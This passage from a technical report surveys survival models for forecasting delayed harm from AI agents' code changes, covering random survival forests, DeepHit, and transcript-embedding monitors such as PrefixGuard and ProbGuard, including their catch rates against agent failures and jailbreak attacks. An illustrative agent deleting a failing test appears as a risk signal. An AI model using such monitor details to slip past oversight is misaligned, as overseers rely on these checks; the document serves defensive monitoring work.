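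Ramos and colleagues address this problem in forests that predict who will never have the event. They accept a split only if enough records remain under observation late in the follow-up. If a leaf still has too few, it takes its long-term estimate from the nearest node above it that has enough. For the new agent, that node would have to include the old agent's actions.

### Splits that the log-rank statistic misses

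A forest can represent the 200 checkout and invoicing changes from the previous section correctly if it splits them by kind. But the log-rank statistic for that split is only 0.37, because checkout changes cause 10 more harms than expected on day 1 and 8.9 fewer on day 90, which nearly cancel. The log-rank statistic comes from the Cox model, so it works best when hazards are proportional. A tree would probably use a different split if one were available.

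Cui and colleagues use a splitting rule based on the largest gap between the two cumulative hazards at any time, which is 0.20 here. *Random Jump Forests* (2026) describes weighted log-rank rules that give some time points more influence than others. If the company needs only a 30-day prediction, it can end every record at day 30, which raises the log-rank statistic for this split to 4.7.

The log-rank rule can also split records by when harm happens rather than by whether it happens at all. Ramos and colleagues simulated 1,600 records in which one input affected only the chance of never having the event and another affected only its timing. The log-rank tree split on the timing input, and the true chance of never having the event differed by 0.002 between the two resulting groups. A tree that instead used a rule comparing late survival split on the other input, and the chance differed by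 0.214.

The search also favours inputs with many possible cut points. A yes-or-no input such as "edits billing code" allows one split, but the number of lines changed may allow hundreds, and one of those can look good by chance. Wright and colleagues correct for the number of cut points before comparing inputs. On simulated data with six informative yes-or-no inputs and 100 continuous noise inputs, the standard forest did about as well as a Cox model, and the corrected forests did better. On a real breast cancer dataset with eight clinical inputs, the methods performed similarly.

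A forest can also choose splits by the C-index. Schmid, Wright and Ziegler (2015) found in *On the use of Harrell's C for clinical risk prediction* that this can improve the forest's C-index, but that log-rank splitting is preferable in noisy data.

### Oblique forests

Ordinary trees split on one input at a time. If risk depends on the sum of two inputs, such as the size of a change and the number of services it affects, a tree needs many splits to approximate the diagonal boundary between low and high risk. Each split leaves fewer observed harms for choosing the next one. An *oblique* tree can split on a weighted sum of several inputs, $\beta^\top x \le c$, so it may need only one split.

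Searching all possible weighted sums would be very slow. In *Accelerated and interpretable oblique random survival forests*, Jaeger, Welden and colleagues (2022) take a single optimisation step on the Cox partial likelihood within each node and use the resulting coefficients as the weights. They then try five random cut points and accept the best if its squared log-rank statistic exceeds 3.84. Otherwise they try other inputs, and after a few failures the node becomes a leaf. The split of ten actions above would fail this test because its squared statistic is 2.

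This version was about 446 times faster than the earlier oblique software and about equally accurate. On 35 medical and other prediction tasks, with 5% to 98% of records censored, its integrated Brier score was on average 12.7% better than that of a Kaplan-Meier curve. The next best kind of method, another forest, was 11.3% better on average.

### Computing cost

The exact log-rank calculation adds up a term for each distinct harm time at every cut point, so the work for one input grows with the number of records multiplied by the number of harm times. *Efficient Log-Rank Updates for Random Survival Forests* (Sverdrup, Yang and LeBlanc, 2025) avoids most of this work by updating the numerator one record at a time and approximating the variance from the expected number of harms on each side. In the example of ten actions, the approximation also gives 1.41. The table shows the paper's times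 for growing one tree with 100 inputs.

| Records | Distinct event times | Exact, seconds | Approximate, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 20,000 | 500 | 4.32 | 0.66 |
| 250,000 | 20 | 14.20 | 11.62 |
| 250,000 | 500 | 57.38 | 14.05 |

At these speeds, growing 1,000 trees one after another on the largest dataset would take about 16 hours with the exact method and 4 hours with the approximation. The two methods had almost identical prediction errors on benchmark data. A company that records harm in whole days over a 90-day horizon has at most 90 distinct harm times, so the approximation would save it less time.

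Memory can also be a limit when there are many inputs. Wright and colleagues tried to fit a standard forest to data from 2,781 patients with about 151,000 genetic inputs, but the program ran out of memory on a machine with 192 GB. Their own version finished in 42 minutes.

### Competing events

In 2014, Ishwaran and colleagues extended random survival forests to competing events such as rollbacks. Each leaf estimates the *cumulative incidence* of each event, which is the probability that it occurs by time $t$ when the other events can happen first. *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis* (2022) explains that a log-rank splitting rule is better for finding inputs that affect the hazard of one event, while a rule based on Gray's test is better for finding those that affect its cumulative incidence.

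## Discrete-time hazard models and DeepHit

A discrete-time hazard model divides time into periods, called *bins*, and predicts a hazard for each one. Any classifier that outputs probabilities can learn these hazards, such as a logistic regression, a set of decision trees or a neural network. *Continuous and discrete-time survival prediction with neural networks* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2021) traces the logistic-regression version to Cox's 1972 paper and a 1975 paper by Brown.

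### One row for each bin at risk

To train the classifier, the company expands each record into one row of training data for every bin in which the action was at risk. Each row holds the action's inputs, the bin number and a label, which is 1 if the action caused harm in that bin and 0 if it did not. The table shows the labels for the eight changes from the first section, with 30-day bins.

| Change | End of record | Days 1–30 | Days 31–60 | Days 61–90 |
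|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | incident on day 12 | 1 | | |
| B | censored on day 20 | | | |
| C | incident on day 30 | 1 | | |
| D | incident on day 45 | 0 | 1 | |
| E | censored on day 51 | 0 | | |
| F | incident on day 70 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G | censored on day 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | censored on day 121 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Change B has no rows because observation ended partway through the first bin, so its label is unknown. Kvamme and Borgan handle such records by moving the censoring time back to the end of the previous bin. They move the time of an observed harm forward to the end of its bin.

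A classifier given only the bin number learns the shares of 1s in the columns, which are 2/7, 1/4 and 1/3. The 90-day risk is then $1 - \frac57\cdot\frac34\cdot\frac23$, or 64%, compared with 61% from the Kaplan-Meier estimate. The difference comes from the partly observed bins of B and E and disappears with one-day bins. Chen derives the Kaplan-Meier estimator as a discrete-time hazard model that uses no inputs and has a grid point at every observed time of harm.

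A simple logistic regression gives each of the action's inputs one coefficient, so an input shifts the log-odds of harm by the same amount in every bin. This is close to assuming proportional hazards. Trees and neural networks can let an input's effect vary between bins, so they can learn that checkout changes fail on day 1 and invoicing changes on day 90.

In the expanded data, all rows from one action should go on the same side of the training and test split, or the test set will include actions the classifier was trained on. Labels of 1 are also very rare. For example, 10,000 actions with 100 harms produce almost 900,000 rows over 90 daily bins, and only 100 of those rows are labeled 1. Dropping rows labeled 0 to balance the labels would inflate every estimated hazard.

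### Why the classifier is a full survival model

Suppose an action causes harm in bin $k$. It must first get through the earlier bins, so the probability of its record is

$$f[k] = h[k]\prod_{m=1}^{k-1}\bigl(1-h[m]\bigr).$$

If observation instead ends after bin $k$ without harm, the probability is $S[k]$, the product of $1-h[m]$ over every bin $m$ up to and including $k$.

Taking the negative logarithm turns either product into a sum with one term per row. For an action $i$ with labels $y_{ij}$ and a last row in bin $k_i$, the loss is

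$$-\sum_{j=1}^{k_i}\Bigl[y_{ij}\log h[j\mid x_i]+(1-y_{ij})\log\bigl(1-h[j\mid x_i]\bigr)\Bigr].$$

This is the ordinary log loss of a classifier on the expanded rows, so training the classifier maximises the likelihood of the survival records. Rows from the same action can be treated as separate observations because each hazard is conditional on no earlier harm, and these conditional probabilities multiply to give the exact probability of the action's record.

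Suppose a model predicts that a change has probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05 of causing harm in four successive bins, and a probability of 0.70 of causing none by the end of the last bin. If the change causes harm in bin 2, the loss is $-\ln 0.10 = 2.30$. If observation ends after bin 2 without harm, the predicted probability of no harm by then is $0.10+0.05+0.70 = 0.85$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.85 = 0.16$.

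The hazards give the same losses. They are 0.05 in bin 1 and $0.10/0.95$, or 0.105, in bin 2. The loss is $-\ln 0.95-\ln 0.105 = 2.30$ for harm in bin 2 and $-\ln 0.95-\ln 0.895 = 0.16$ for censoring after bin 2.

A record that ends on day 45 has no label for a 90-day classifier, but a discrete-time model can use it because the company knows that the action caused no harm in the first 30 days. Like the Cox model, a discrete-time model needs no estimate of $G$, but dependent censoring still biases it.

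The model can also predict beyond an agent's follow-up, but the prediction depends on the classifier. With 15-day bins, the newly released agent from the earlier sections has rows only in the first three bins. A logistic regression with one coefficient for the agent's version estimates no difference between the agents, so it applies the old agent's hazards to the last three bins and correctly predicts a 90-day risk of 20%. A neural network with a separate output for each bin could predict almost anything for the new agent in those bins, because it has no training rows for that agent there.

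### Hazard outputs and softmax outputs

A neural network can produce all the hazards at once, so the company does not have to store the expanded rows. Gensheimer and Narasimhan (2019) introduced such a network in *A scalable discrete-time survival model for neural networks*. It has one output $\phi_j(x)$ per bin and converts each output to a hazard with the logistic function, $h[j\mid x]=1/(1+e^{-\phi_j(x)})$.

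Another option is to predict the probability that harm falls in each bin. A *softmax* turns the network's outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. With $m$ bins and one extra class for no harm by the end of the last bin, they are

$$f[j\mid x]=\frac{e^{\phi_j(x)}}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{m}e^{\phi_k(x)}},\qquad S[m\mid x]=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{m}e^{\phi_k(x)}}.$$

Both designs use the same likelihood, but they can give different results because developers usually stop training a network before it reaches the best fit to the training data. Kvamme and Borgan found that hazard outputs performed slightly better in simulations and on real data.

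*CenTime* (2023) describes three weaknesses of the softmax design. The design treats the bins as separate classes and ignores their order. More bins require more parameters, which raises the risk of overfitting. And if no training record has an event in some bin, its predicted probability can fall to zero, after which the network stops learning about that bin. This last problem is likely when harm is rare. If 100 harms are spread at random over 90 daily bins, about 29 of the bins will contain none.

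### Choosing the bins and interpolating between them

Kvamme and Borgan tested different numbers of bins on simulated data with 45 inputs and 37% censoring. With 3,000 training records, 25 bins worked best, and 100 or 250 were much worse. With 10,000 or 50,000 records, 100 and 250 bins generally did as well as 25 or better. The number of bins and the size of the training set mattered much more than the choice between hazard and softmax outputs. An earlier simulation by Gensheimer and Narasimhan found that the choice of bins made no difference, but it used a single yes-or-no input and measured only ranking.

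Bins can have equal widths, or boundaries chosen so that the Kaplan-Meier curve falls by the same amount in each bin. The second method makes bins narrow where harms are frequent. It gave slightly better results in the simulations with few bins.

A discrete-time model predicts a survival curve made of steps. In the four-bin example, $S$ is 0.95 at the end of bin 1 and 0.85 at the end of bin 2. Halfway through bin 2, the step curve is still at 0.95, which gives a risk of only 5%. Assuming a constant density within the bin makes the curve a straight line there and gives 0.90, while assuming a constant hazard gives $\sqrt{0.95\times0.85}$, or 0.899. Kvamme and Borgan found almost no difference between the two interpolations. Both made coarse grids much more usable, and with only five bins the curves did very poorly without interpolation.

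But interpolation cannot recover the timing of events within a bin. For the 200 checkout and invoicing changes, the Kaplan-Meier method with two bins puts the boundaries at day 1 and day 90. The model can then predict the correct 90-day risk of 20% for invoicing changes, but interpolation gives a 30-day risk of about 7% when the true risk is zero. Three equal bins would avoid this error. The company should therefore put a bin boundary at every horizon it uses for decisions.

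Kvamme and Borgan also proposed PC-Hazard, which assumes a constant hazard within each bin but uses the exact times of harm and censoring. Change B therefore contributes 20 days to the estimate, and change E contributes 51. With no inputs and 30-day bins, the model gives the eight changes a 90-day risk of 61%, the same as Kaplan-Meier. In the simulations, PC-Hazard did better than the interpolated hazard model when there were five bins, and the differences were otherwise very small.

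### DeepHit's network and its two losses

Lee, Zame and colleagues designed *DeepHit* (2018) for competing events, or *causes*. In the company's case, these could be an incident and a rollback. A *shared network* first computes a representation of the action. Each cause has its own *cause-specific network*, which takes this representation and the original inputs. A single softmax covers every combination of cause and bin, so raising the probability of a rollback in one bin lowers the combined probability of the other combinations.

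In the original experiments, the shared network had one layer and each cause-specific network had two. The predicted probability that cause $k$ occurs in bin $s$ is $y_{k,s}(x)$, and the sum of these probabilities up to bin $t$ is the cumulative incidence $F_k(t\mid x)$.

The first part of the loss is the likelihood. For a record that ends in bin $s_i$, with cause $k_i$ if there was an event,

$$L_1=-\sum_{i\text{ with event}}\log y_{k_i,s_i}(x_i)-\sum_{i\text{ censored}}\log\Bigl(1-\sum_k F_k(s_i\mid x_i)\Bigr).$$

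With one cause, this is the same likelihood as before. The second part penalises wrong rankings:

$$L_2=\sum_k\alpha_k\sum_{(i,j)\in P_k}\exp\left(-\frac{F_k(s_i\mid x_i)-F_k(s_i\mid x_j)}{\sigma}\right).$$

The set $P_k$ contains the pairs in which action $i$ had event $k$ and the record of action $j$ lasted longer. Like Antolini's C-index, this term compares the two predictions at the time of action $i$'s event. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the predicted risk of harm by that time was 15% for action $i$, which caused harm, and 25% for action $j$. The pair adds $e^{1}$, or 2.72, to the term before weighting. If the predictions were swapped, it would add 0.37.

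Lee and colleagues minimise $L_1+L_2$ and use the same weight $\alpha$ for every cause. Kvamme and colleagues use a different formula in the paper that introduced pycox, a widely used Python package for survival models:

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{likelihood}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{ranking}}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 therefore removes the ranking term from the original formula but removes the likelihood from the pycox formula. For the music-service data described earlier, Kvamme and colleagues selected $\alpha=0.001$, which gives the ranking term 999 times the weight of the likelihood in the pycox formula. The same value would nearly remove the ranking term from the original formula.

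### The original experiments

Lee and colleagues tested DeepHit on medical and simulated data, using one-month time bins. The table gives Antolini's C-index for 60,400 heart transplant patients (UNOS) and 1,981 breast cancer patients (METABRIC). About half the records in each dataset were censored.

| Model | UNOS | METABRIC |
|---|---|---|
| Cox model | 0.566 | 0.648 |
| DeepSurv | 0.563 | 0.648 |
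| Random survival forest | 0.575 | 0.672 |
| DeepHit, likelihood only | 0.573 | 0.646 |
| DeepHit, likelihood and ranking | 0.589 | 0.691 |

Without its ranking term, DeepHit did no better than the Cox model on the breast cancer data, so its advantage there came entirely from training on a smooth version of the measure used to test it. On UNOS, an AdaBoost classifier adjusted for censoring reached 0.582, and DeepHit's lead over it was not statistically significant.

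The network itself made more difference in a dataset of 68,325 patients with two competing causes of death. For deaths from breast cancer, the C-index was 0.639 for a Cox model, 0.736 for DeepHit with only the likelihood term and 0.752 for DeepHit with both terms. Only 1.3% of patients died from cardiovascular disease. For those deaths, the C-index was 0.684 for DeepHit and 0.672 for the Cox model, a difference that was not statistically significant.

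The paper reports no measure of calibration. Lee and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ by how well the model ranked patients in validation data, not by how accurate its probabilities were.

### How the ranking term distorts probabilities

Suppose one group of changes has a 20% risk of harm by a certain bin and another has a 10% risk. In a pair with one change from each group, the probability that only the riskier change causes harm is $0.20\times0.90=0.18$. The probability that only the safer one does is $0.10\times0.80=0.08$. If the two predicted risks differ by $d$, the expected ranking loss for the pair is

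$$0.18\,e^{-d/\sigma}+0.08\,e^{d/\sigma},$$

which is smallest when $d=\frac{\sigma}{2}\ln\frac{0.18}{0.08}$, or about $0.41\sigma$. The ranking term therefore favours a gap of 4 percentage points if $\sigma$ is 0.1, 20 points if it is 0.5 and 41 points if it is 1. The true gap is 10 points. The term also ignores the overall level of risk, since predictions of 70% and 90% have the same loss as predictions of 5% and 25%.

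The likelihood term pulls the predictions back towards the true risks, but less strongly as the ranking term gets more weight. Kvamme and colleagues found that tuning DeepHit by the C-index put more weight on the ranking term, and the tuned models often had the best C-index but the worst Brier scores. A company that wants accurate probabilities can set the ranking weight to zero or choose it by the likelihood on validation data.

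### The missing final bin

The original DeepHit has no output for "no event by the end of the last bin". Lee and colleagues assume that exactly one event eventually happens to each patient, which is reasonable for death if the last bin is late enough. But with two event types (incidents and rollbacks) and three 30-day bins, the six outputs would have to add up to 1, so the model would predict that every change causes an incident or gets rolled back within 90 days.

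Suppose 100 changes follow the probabilities in the four-bin example exactly, so that 70 are still harmless after bin 4. Without a final "beyond" class, the loss for each of those 70 would be $-\ln 0$, which is infinite. One way to avoid this is to treat them as censored after bin 3. The best-fitting probabilities are then 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.75, although the true probability for the last bin is 0.05. The first three are still correct, so when the model is trained on the likelihood alone, the error can be confined to the last bin.

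Qi, Yu and Greiner (2024), in *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction*, blame both the missing bin and the ranking term for DeepHit's poor calibration. In their example from FLCHAIN, a medical dataset with 72% censoring, DeepHit predicted a survival probability of zero for everyone at the last time point, when 68% of people were still event-free according to the Kaplan-Meier curve.

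They also tested a way to recalibrate finished survival curves. For each record in a separate calibration set, the method finds the predicted survival probability at the observed event time. If the record is censored, the method spreads it over the probabilities still possible. For example, if half of these probabilities are below 0.3, the method relabels 0.3 as 0.5 on every new curve. This improved calibration in 95 of 104 comparisons across 15 datasets and seven kinds of model. But relabelling can't change a curve's final value if that value is zero, so the method could not fully correct DeepHit's calibration. An earlier method that moves the curves along the time axis worked better for DeepHit.

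The example from Qi and colleagues shows a fault in models that lack a final bin for all later times. Other researchers had already found the simple remedy of adding one. Kvamme and Borgan's 2021 softmax model includes it as an extra class, and Chen recommends it as a placeholder. If the predicted survival curves all reach zero at the end although many actions remain harmless, the company can tell that the final bin is missing.

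Adding a bin does not correct the distortion from DeepHit's ranking term. *Deep Learning-Based Discrete Calibrated Survival Prediction* (2022) changes both the loss and the bin spacing, and reports the best calibration among the discrete-time models it compares on three medical datasets. *Deep Kernel Aalen-Johansen Estimator* (Shen and Chen, 2025) still adds DeepHit's ranking term to the loss of a newer model for competing events.

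## Survival models built on transformer embeddings of transcripts and text

The models in the previous sections need inputs that someone has defined in advance, such as "edits billing code". Bogdanov and colleagues, for example, gave their hazard model only the experimental conditions and the model family. But an AI agent also leaves a *transcript*, a log of its actions and the responses it received. A *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind current language models, can turn each piece of the transcript into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A survival head can then use the embeddings to predict harm.

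A literature search found no survival head trained on agent transcripts to predict later harm, although one may exist. The evidence comes from models that predict whether an agent will fail its task, and from survival heads trained on other data, mostly medical.

### From a transcript to a survival curve

Suppose the agent takes 40 steps to change how the company rounds invoices, and the last step merges the change. A survival model could follow the run like this:

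1. Split the transcript into steps, each with one action and the response to it.
2. Embed every action and response. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, used an existing text encoder that returns 3,072 numbers for each.
3. Combine the embeddings of the first $k$ steps into one vector $z_k$, either by averaging them (*pooling*) or with a second network that reads the sequence.
4. Feed $z_k$ to a survival head, which outputs a hazard for each time bin after the merge.
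5. Train the head on past runs, including those whose records end without harm.
6. Repeat the calculation after each new step.

In its simplest form, the head computes

$$h_k[j]=\sigma(w_j^\top z_k+b_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the weights $w_j$ and $b_j$ come from training with the discrete-time likelihood. The hazards give a survival curve in the usual way. After step 10, when the agent has only read the billing code, the model might predict a hazard of 0.01 in each of three 30-day bins, which gives a 90-day risk of 3%. At step 25 the agent deletes a failing test. The hazards rise to 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03, and the risk to 12%, so the company can ask for a review before the merge.

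Pooling ignores the order of the steps, but this may not matter much. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted after each step whether an agent's run would soon fail, using weighted word counts instead of transformer embeddings. They compared a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of earlier steps, with a simpler network without that memory. The recurrent network did better on two of four benchmarks and worse on the other two, with average differences of at most 2.4 percentage points in area under the precision-recall curve. A later section covers models of conversations that also use how far the embedding moves between turns.

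### Frozen encoders and fine-tuning

With a *frozen* encoder, the company computes each embedding once, stores it and trains only the head. But the encoder wasn't trained to recognise harm, so two code changes that differ by one character may have almost the same embedding, even if only one charges customers twice.

*Fine-tuning* also updates the encoder during training, so the encoder can learn such distinctions. This takes far more memory, especially for long transcripts, and fits millions or billions of weights to a small number of harms. It also changes the embeddings, so the company can't reuse stored ones.

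The studies of pretrained survival models below all keep the encoder frozen, so they don't show which approach is better. *Adaptation Interfaces for In-Context Tabular Foundation Models in Time-to-Event Prediction* (Pham, Cotugno and colleagues, 2026) calls some of its variants fine-tuning, but these train only a new output layer.

### One Cox score or a hazard for each bin

A Cox head gives each action a single score and takes the shape of the hazard curve from a baseline shared by all actions. A linear Cox head on a pooled embedding has 3,072 weights, while a head with separate weights for each of 12 weekly bins has 12 times as many. The extra weights let the head learn that a rounding fault will cause harm only at the quarterly billing run. As a compromise, the company can share the weights across bins and vary only the intercept $b_j$, as in the previous section's simple logistic regression.

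Pham and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using tables instead of text. They used three *tabular foundation models*, which are transformers pretrained on many tables. Such a model predicts the outcome for a new row from labelled rows supplied with it, without further training. The researchers froze these models and attached Cox, DeepHit and multi-task logistic regression (MTLR) heads. MTLR gives each bin $j$ a score $\eta_j$ and makes the probability of harm in bin $k$ proportional to $\exp(\eta_k+\dots+\eta_K)$, where $K$ is the last bin.

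Across 74 datasets, the Cox heads had the most consistently good integrated Brier scores. On the nine datasets with at least 4,000 records, they also scored best on Antolini's C-index. DeepHit did better on the C-index than on the Brier score, as expected from its ranking loss. On the 40 datasets with fewer than 500 records, an ordinary random survival forest ranked best overall. These results are a reason to start with a Cox head, although the experiments did not test faults with a delayed trigger. On four datasets with competing events, however, MTLR was the best of the three heads and Cox was generally the weakest.

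### Text that reveals the outcome

A model must use only text that existed at the time of prediction. An exported transcript may include a comment added weeks later, such as "reverted after the invoice incident", or a ticket status that someone changed after the harm. A model trained on such text would score well in tests but fail in use. The company should store the time of each piece of text and rebuild the transcript as it stood at the time of prediction.

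Medical researchers face the same problem with diagnoses that doctors record at discharge. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Clinical Survival Analysis via Survival-Aware Adaptation*, Pham, Cotugno and colleagues (2026) used only data from the first 24 hours of intensive care and filtered diagnoses by time.

The encoder can also leak information. If the company tests a model on public code from 2024 with an encoder trained in 2026, the encoder may have learned from later bug reports about that code.

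The final length of a run is unknown while it is in progress, and even its length so far can be a misleading predictor of failure. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study of 9,374 agent runs in which longer runs failed more often, but the relationship reversed once the researchers controlled for task difficulty.

### Choosing prediction points

A prediction made before the merge estimates the risk of harm after it, among runs that begin the same way and end in a merge. A harmful run may contain no mistake by its fifth step, so the predicted risk at that step should be close to the average for runs with similar beginnings. A survival model should use the run's eventual outcome as the label at every prediction point. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) instead uses the first uncorrected critical error to separate sound beginnings from those already on a path to failure.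 Such labels suit a detector of mistakes already made.

If the agent keeps monitoring its change after the merge, the transcript continues to grow. To update the curve on day 14, the model should learn only from changes that were still under observation and had caused no harm by day 14, and it should count time from that day. Statisticians call this *landmarking*. Among the eight changes in the first section, change A drops out because its incident was on day 12. Change B contributes six more days without harm, and change C contributes an incident 16 days after day 14.

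The prediction points should follow a rule that does not depend on the outcome, such as every tenth step or every Monday. *TrajSurv* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attached a Cox head to the last state of a network that processes hospital measurements, and counted time from each patient's last observation. In the company's data, the last entry before an incident might show the agent investigating customers' complaints. A model trained to predict from that entry would learn to recognise investigations, and its predictions would come too late to be useful.

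A run with 40 prediction points appears in the training data 40 times but provides only one outcome. Huang and colleagues average the loss within each run so long runs do not count more than short ones. Confidence intervals should likewise come from resampling whole runs.

In the PrefixGuard experiments, a longer prediction horizon gave earlier warnings but did not always catch more failures. With thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 10%, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark.

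### Thousands of dimensions and few harms

With 1,000 training actions and 3,072 embedding dimensions, a linear score can almost always put the training actions in any order. It could rank them perfectly even if the incident dates were random, so a good fit to the training data is not evidence that the score can predict incidents.

Gill and colleagues reduced each embedding to 128 numbers before combining the steps, but the layer that does this adds about 393,000 weights. Principal component analysis can reduce the dimensions without using outcomes, by keeping the directions in which the embeddings vary most. However, this may discard a direction that helps predict harm, and the company must fit the analysis on the training data only. The company could also train the encoder on common events, such as failed tests, and then train only the head on the rare incidents. Models of health records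 are trained in a similar way.

### New agents and new models

If the same agent's runs appear in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by recognising the agent's style or its usual tasks. The company should put all runs from one agent, and all repeated attempts at one task, on the same side of the split. Huang and colleagues used runs from 17 agent implementations but did not test PrefixGuard on unseen agents or tasks.

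Gill and colleagues tested unseen tasks and models. They collected 50 runs per task from each of three language models on customer service, function-calling and medical benchmarks. They trained a transformer to place successful and failed runs of the same task far apart. It judged a new run by comparing it with four successful and four failed runs of that task.

| Trained on runs from | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-80B | GPT-5-mini |
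|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.827 | 0.814 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.768 | 0.886 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.776 | 0.820 | 0.861 |
| All three | 0.840 | 0.893 | 0.863 |

The table gives the AUROC for each model's runs on new tasks. Predictors trained on one model averaged 0.858 on that model and 0.795 on the others. Training on two models raised the average on the third to 0.835, so a company that expects to replace its agent's model should train on several. But the predictor could compare the new model's runs with labelled examples of the same task, and a company would rarely have four harmful versions of one code change to use this way.

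The choice of embedding also affects whether the head still works after the company replaces the agent's model. A head trained on the agent's internal activations usually stops working, while one that uses text embeddings from a separate encoder still runs, although its predictions may be worse. If the company replaces the encoder, it has to recompute every embedding and retrain the head.

### Pretrained models of health records

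The closest large test of survival heads on transformer embeddings uses hospital records. A patient's record resembles a transcript because it is a long sequence of coded events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory tests. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of pretraining a transformer with about 120 million parameters on such records. Its larger dataset, from Columbia University's medical centre, had 6.7 million patients, about 4 million in the training set.

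The researchers compared three training objectives with the same transformer. The first trains it to predict the next code in the record, much as a language model predicts the next word. The second trains it to predict the time until each code next appears. The third, their own objective ORA, trains it to also predict the value that comes with the code, such as a test result. For each code, the ORA model outputs a grid of probabilities over time bins and value bins. If the code never appears again, the loss treats it as censored, as DeepHit does.

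The researchers then froze each transformer, embedded every patient's history up to discharge from hospital and trained a DeepHit head to predict the time to a first diagnosis. The baseline was DeepHit trained on features computed from the records, without a pretrained transformer. The table gives the C-index at Columbia:

| Condition | DeepHit baseline | Next code | Time to each code | Time and value (ORA) |
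|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.615 | 0.724 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
| Stroke | 0.637 | 0.769 | 0.795 | 0.793 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.495 | 0.564 | 0.694 | 0.743 |
| Fatty liver disease | 0.602 | 0.637 | 0.664 | 0.692 |

The gain over the baseline was smallest for fatty liver disease, at 0.09. For heart attack it was 0.177, and most of that came from pretraining the model to predict only the next code. Learning to predict times as well added 0.051. Two earlier pretrained models, MOTOR and SurvivEHR, scored 0.792 and 0.821 for heart attack, so ORA was not the best model for that task.

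The gains were much smaller for yes-or-no predictions, where the baseline was XGBoost, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence. For stroke, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.872 and ORA had 0.870. For heart attack, the scores were 0.833 and 0.850. This suggests that the DeepHit baseline was weak and that the gap of 0.177 overstates the value of embeddings, although the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable. The study had no Cox model or random survival forest as a baseline and did not measure calibration.

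A company could similarly pretrain an encoder to predict the time to the next failed test, alert or rollback. It would probably have far less data than the 1.6 billion events in the Columbia training set.

### ProbGuard and complete labels by sampling

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) predicts from the first few words of a language model's response whether the full response will be unsafe. It defines the risk after $k$ *tokens* (words or parts of words) as the probability that the response becomes unsafe if the model continues from there. To estimate this risk, Huang and colleagues let the model continue 16 times from the same point, for up to 512 tokens each, and had a trained judge model label each result. If 4 of the 16 responses are unsafe, the predictor's target is 0.25.

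ProbGuard is a language model whose main version has 8 billion parameters. At each position it reads a weighted average of the embeddings of the 50 most likely tokens, so its input reflects words the monitored model might have chosen as well as those it did. It does not need that model's internal activations. The researchers trained ProbGuard on 3,000 harmful prompts with log loss, using the sampled shares as labels.

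These labels need no correction for censoring, because the researchers can run every continuation to its end or to the 512-token limit and then judge it immediately. Every record therefore has a known outcome over the same horizon, though the researchers do not discuss censoring themselves. Text after the limit could still be unsafe, so the target is the risk within 512 tokens. The company cannot label a code change this way, because it cannot merge the change 16 times and wait 90 days each time.

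In tests after ten tokens, with three language models and three sets of prompts, ProbGuard had a lower Brier score than all 13 alternatives in all nine combinations. For Qwen3-8B on one set of prompts, its score was 0.014, compared with 0.115 for the best alternative. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and sampled risk, was the lowest in eight of the nine combinations.

These Brier scores measure the distance from the sampled share, so they are not comparable with scores against yes-or-no outcomes. The test also favoured ProbGuard, which was trained on this kind of target, while many of the alternatives were built to classify text already written. The judge model also wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe responses in one labelled set.

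ProbGuard also stopped most attacks designed to make Qwen3-8B give harmful answers. Without it, six kinds of attack succeeded 54% of the time on one set of prompts and 38% on another. When ProbGuard could stop the response after ten tokens, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on both sets. All these prompts were harmful, so the test does not measure how often ProbGuard would interrupt a harmless answer.

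*ATLAS* (Nissen, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates a whole survival curve by sampling, without a survival head. A sequence model learns to predict a patient's next state, then generates up to 10,000 possible futures from the patient's history. The Kaplan-Meier method turns these futures into a curve. In two simulations with known true curves, the best version's average error after the start of follow-up was 62% to 84% lower than the best direct survival model's. More samples cannot correct a sequence model that has learned the wrong probabilities, and the researchers have not yet tested the method on real records.

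### Tabular foundation models for small datasets

If the company has only a few hundred past actions, it could describe each with a short list of inputs and use a tabular foundation model. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (Kim, Lai and Zhang, 2026) turns each record into several yes-or-no questions, such as whether the action had caused harm by day 30 and whether it had by day 90, and leaves out any question whose answer is unknown.

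Leaving out unknown answers creates the bias described in the second section, so Kim and colleagues add weights. When the question is whether an action causes harm by time $t$, an action that has caused none by then has weight 1, and one that caused harm at an earlier time $T$ has weight $G(t)/G(T)$. In the example of 1,000 actions, the 106 early harms get a weight of 0.5 for the 90-day question, and the 47 later harms and 400 harmless actions get a weight of 1. The weighted harms add up to 100 out of a total weight of 500, which gives the correct risk of 20%. The pretrained model cannot use weights when it reads the labelled rows, so the researchers apply them when they recalibrate its predictions.

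They tested the approach on 54 datasets with a median of 482 records. The best combination used a model called MITRA:

| Model | C-index | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| MITRA | 0.699 | 0.152 |
| Cox model | 0.695 | 0.158 |
| Random survival forest | 0.692 | 0.162 |
| DeepSurv | 0.665 | 0.172 |
| DeepHit | 0.622 | 0.200 |

MITRA's lead over the Cox model is small. Its ranking improved most on datasets with fewer than 200 training records, but its Brier score on those datasets was typically worse than the best older method's. On six datasets where the models updated their predictions over time, a random survival forest and a joint statistical model had the best average ranks.

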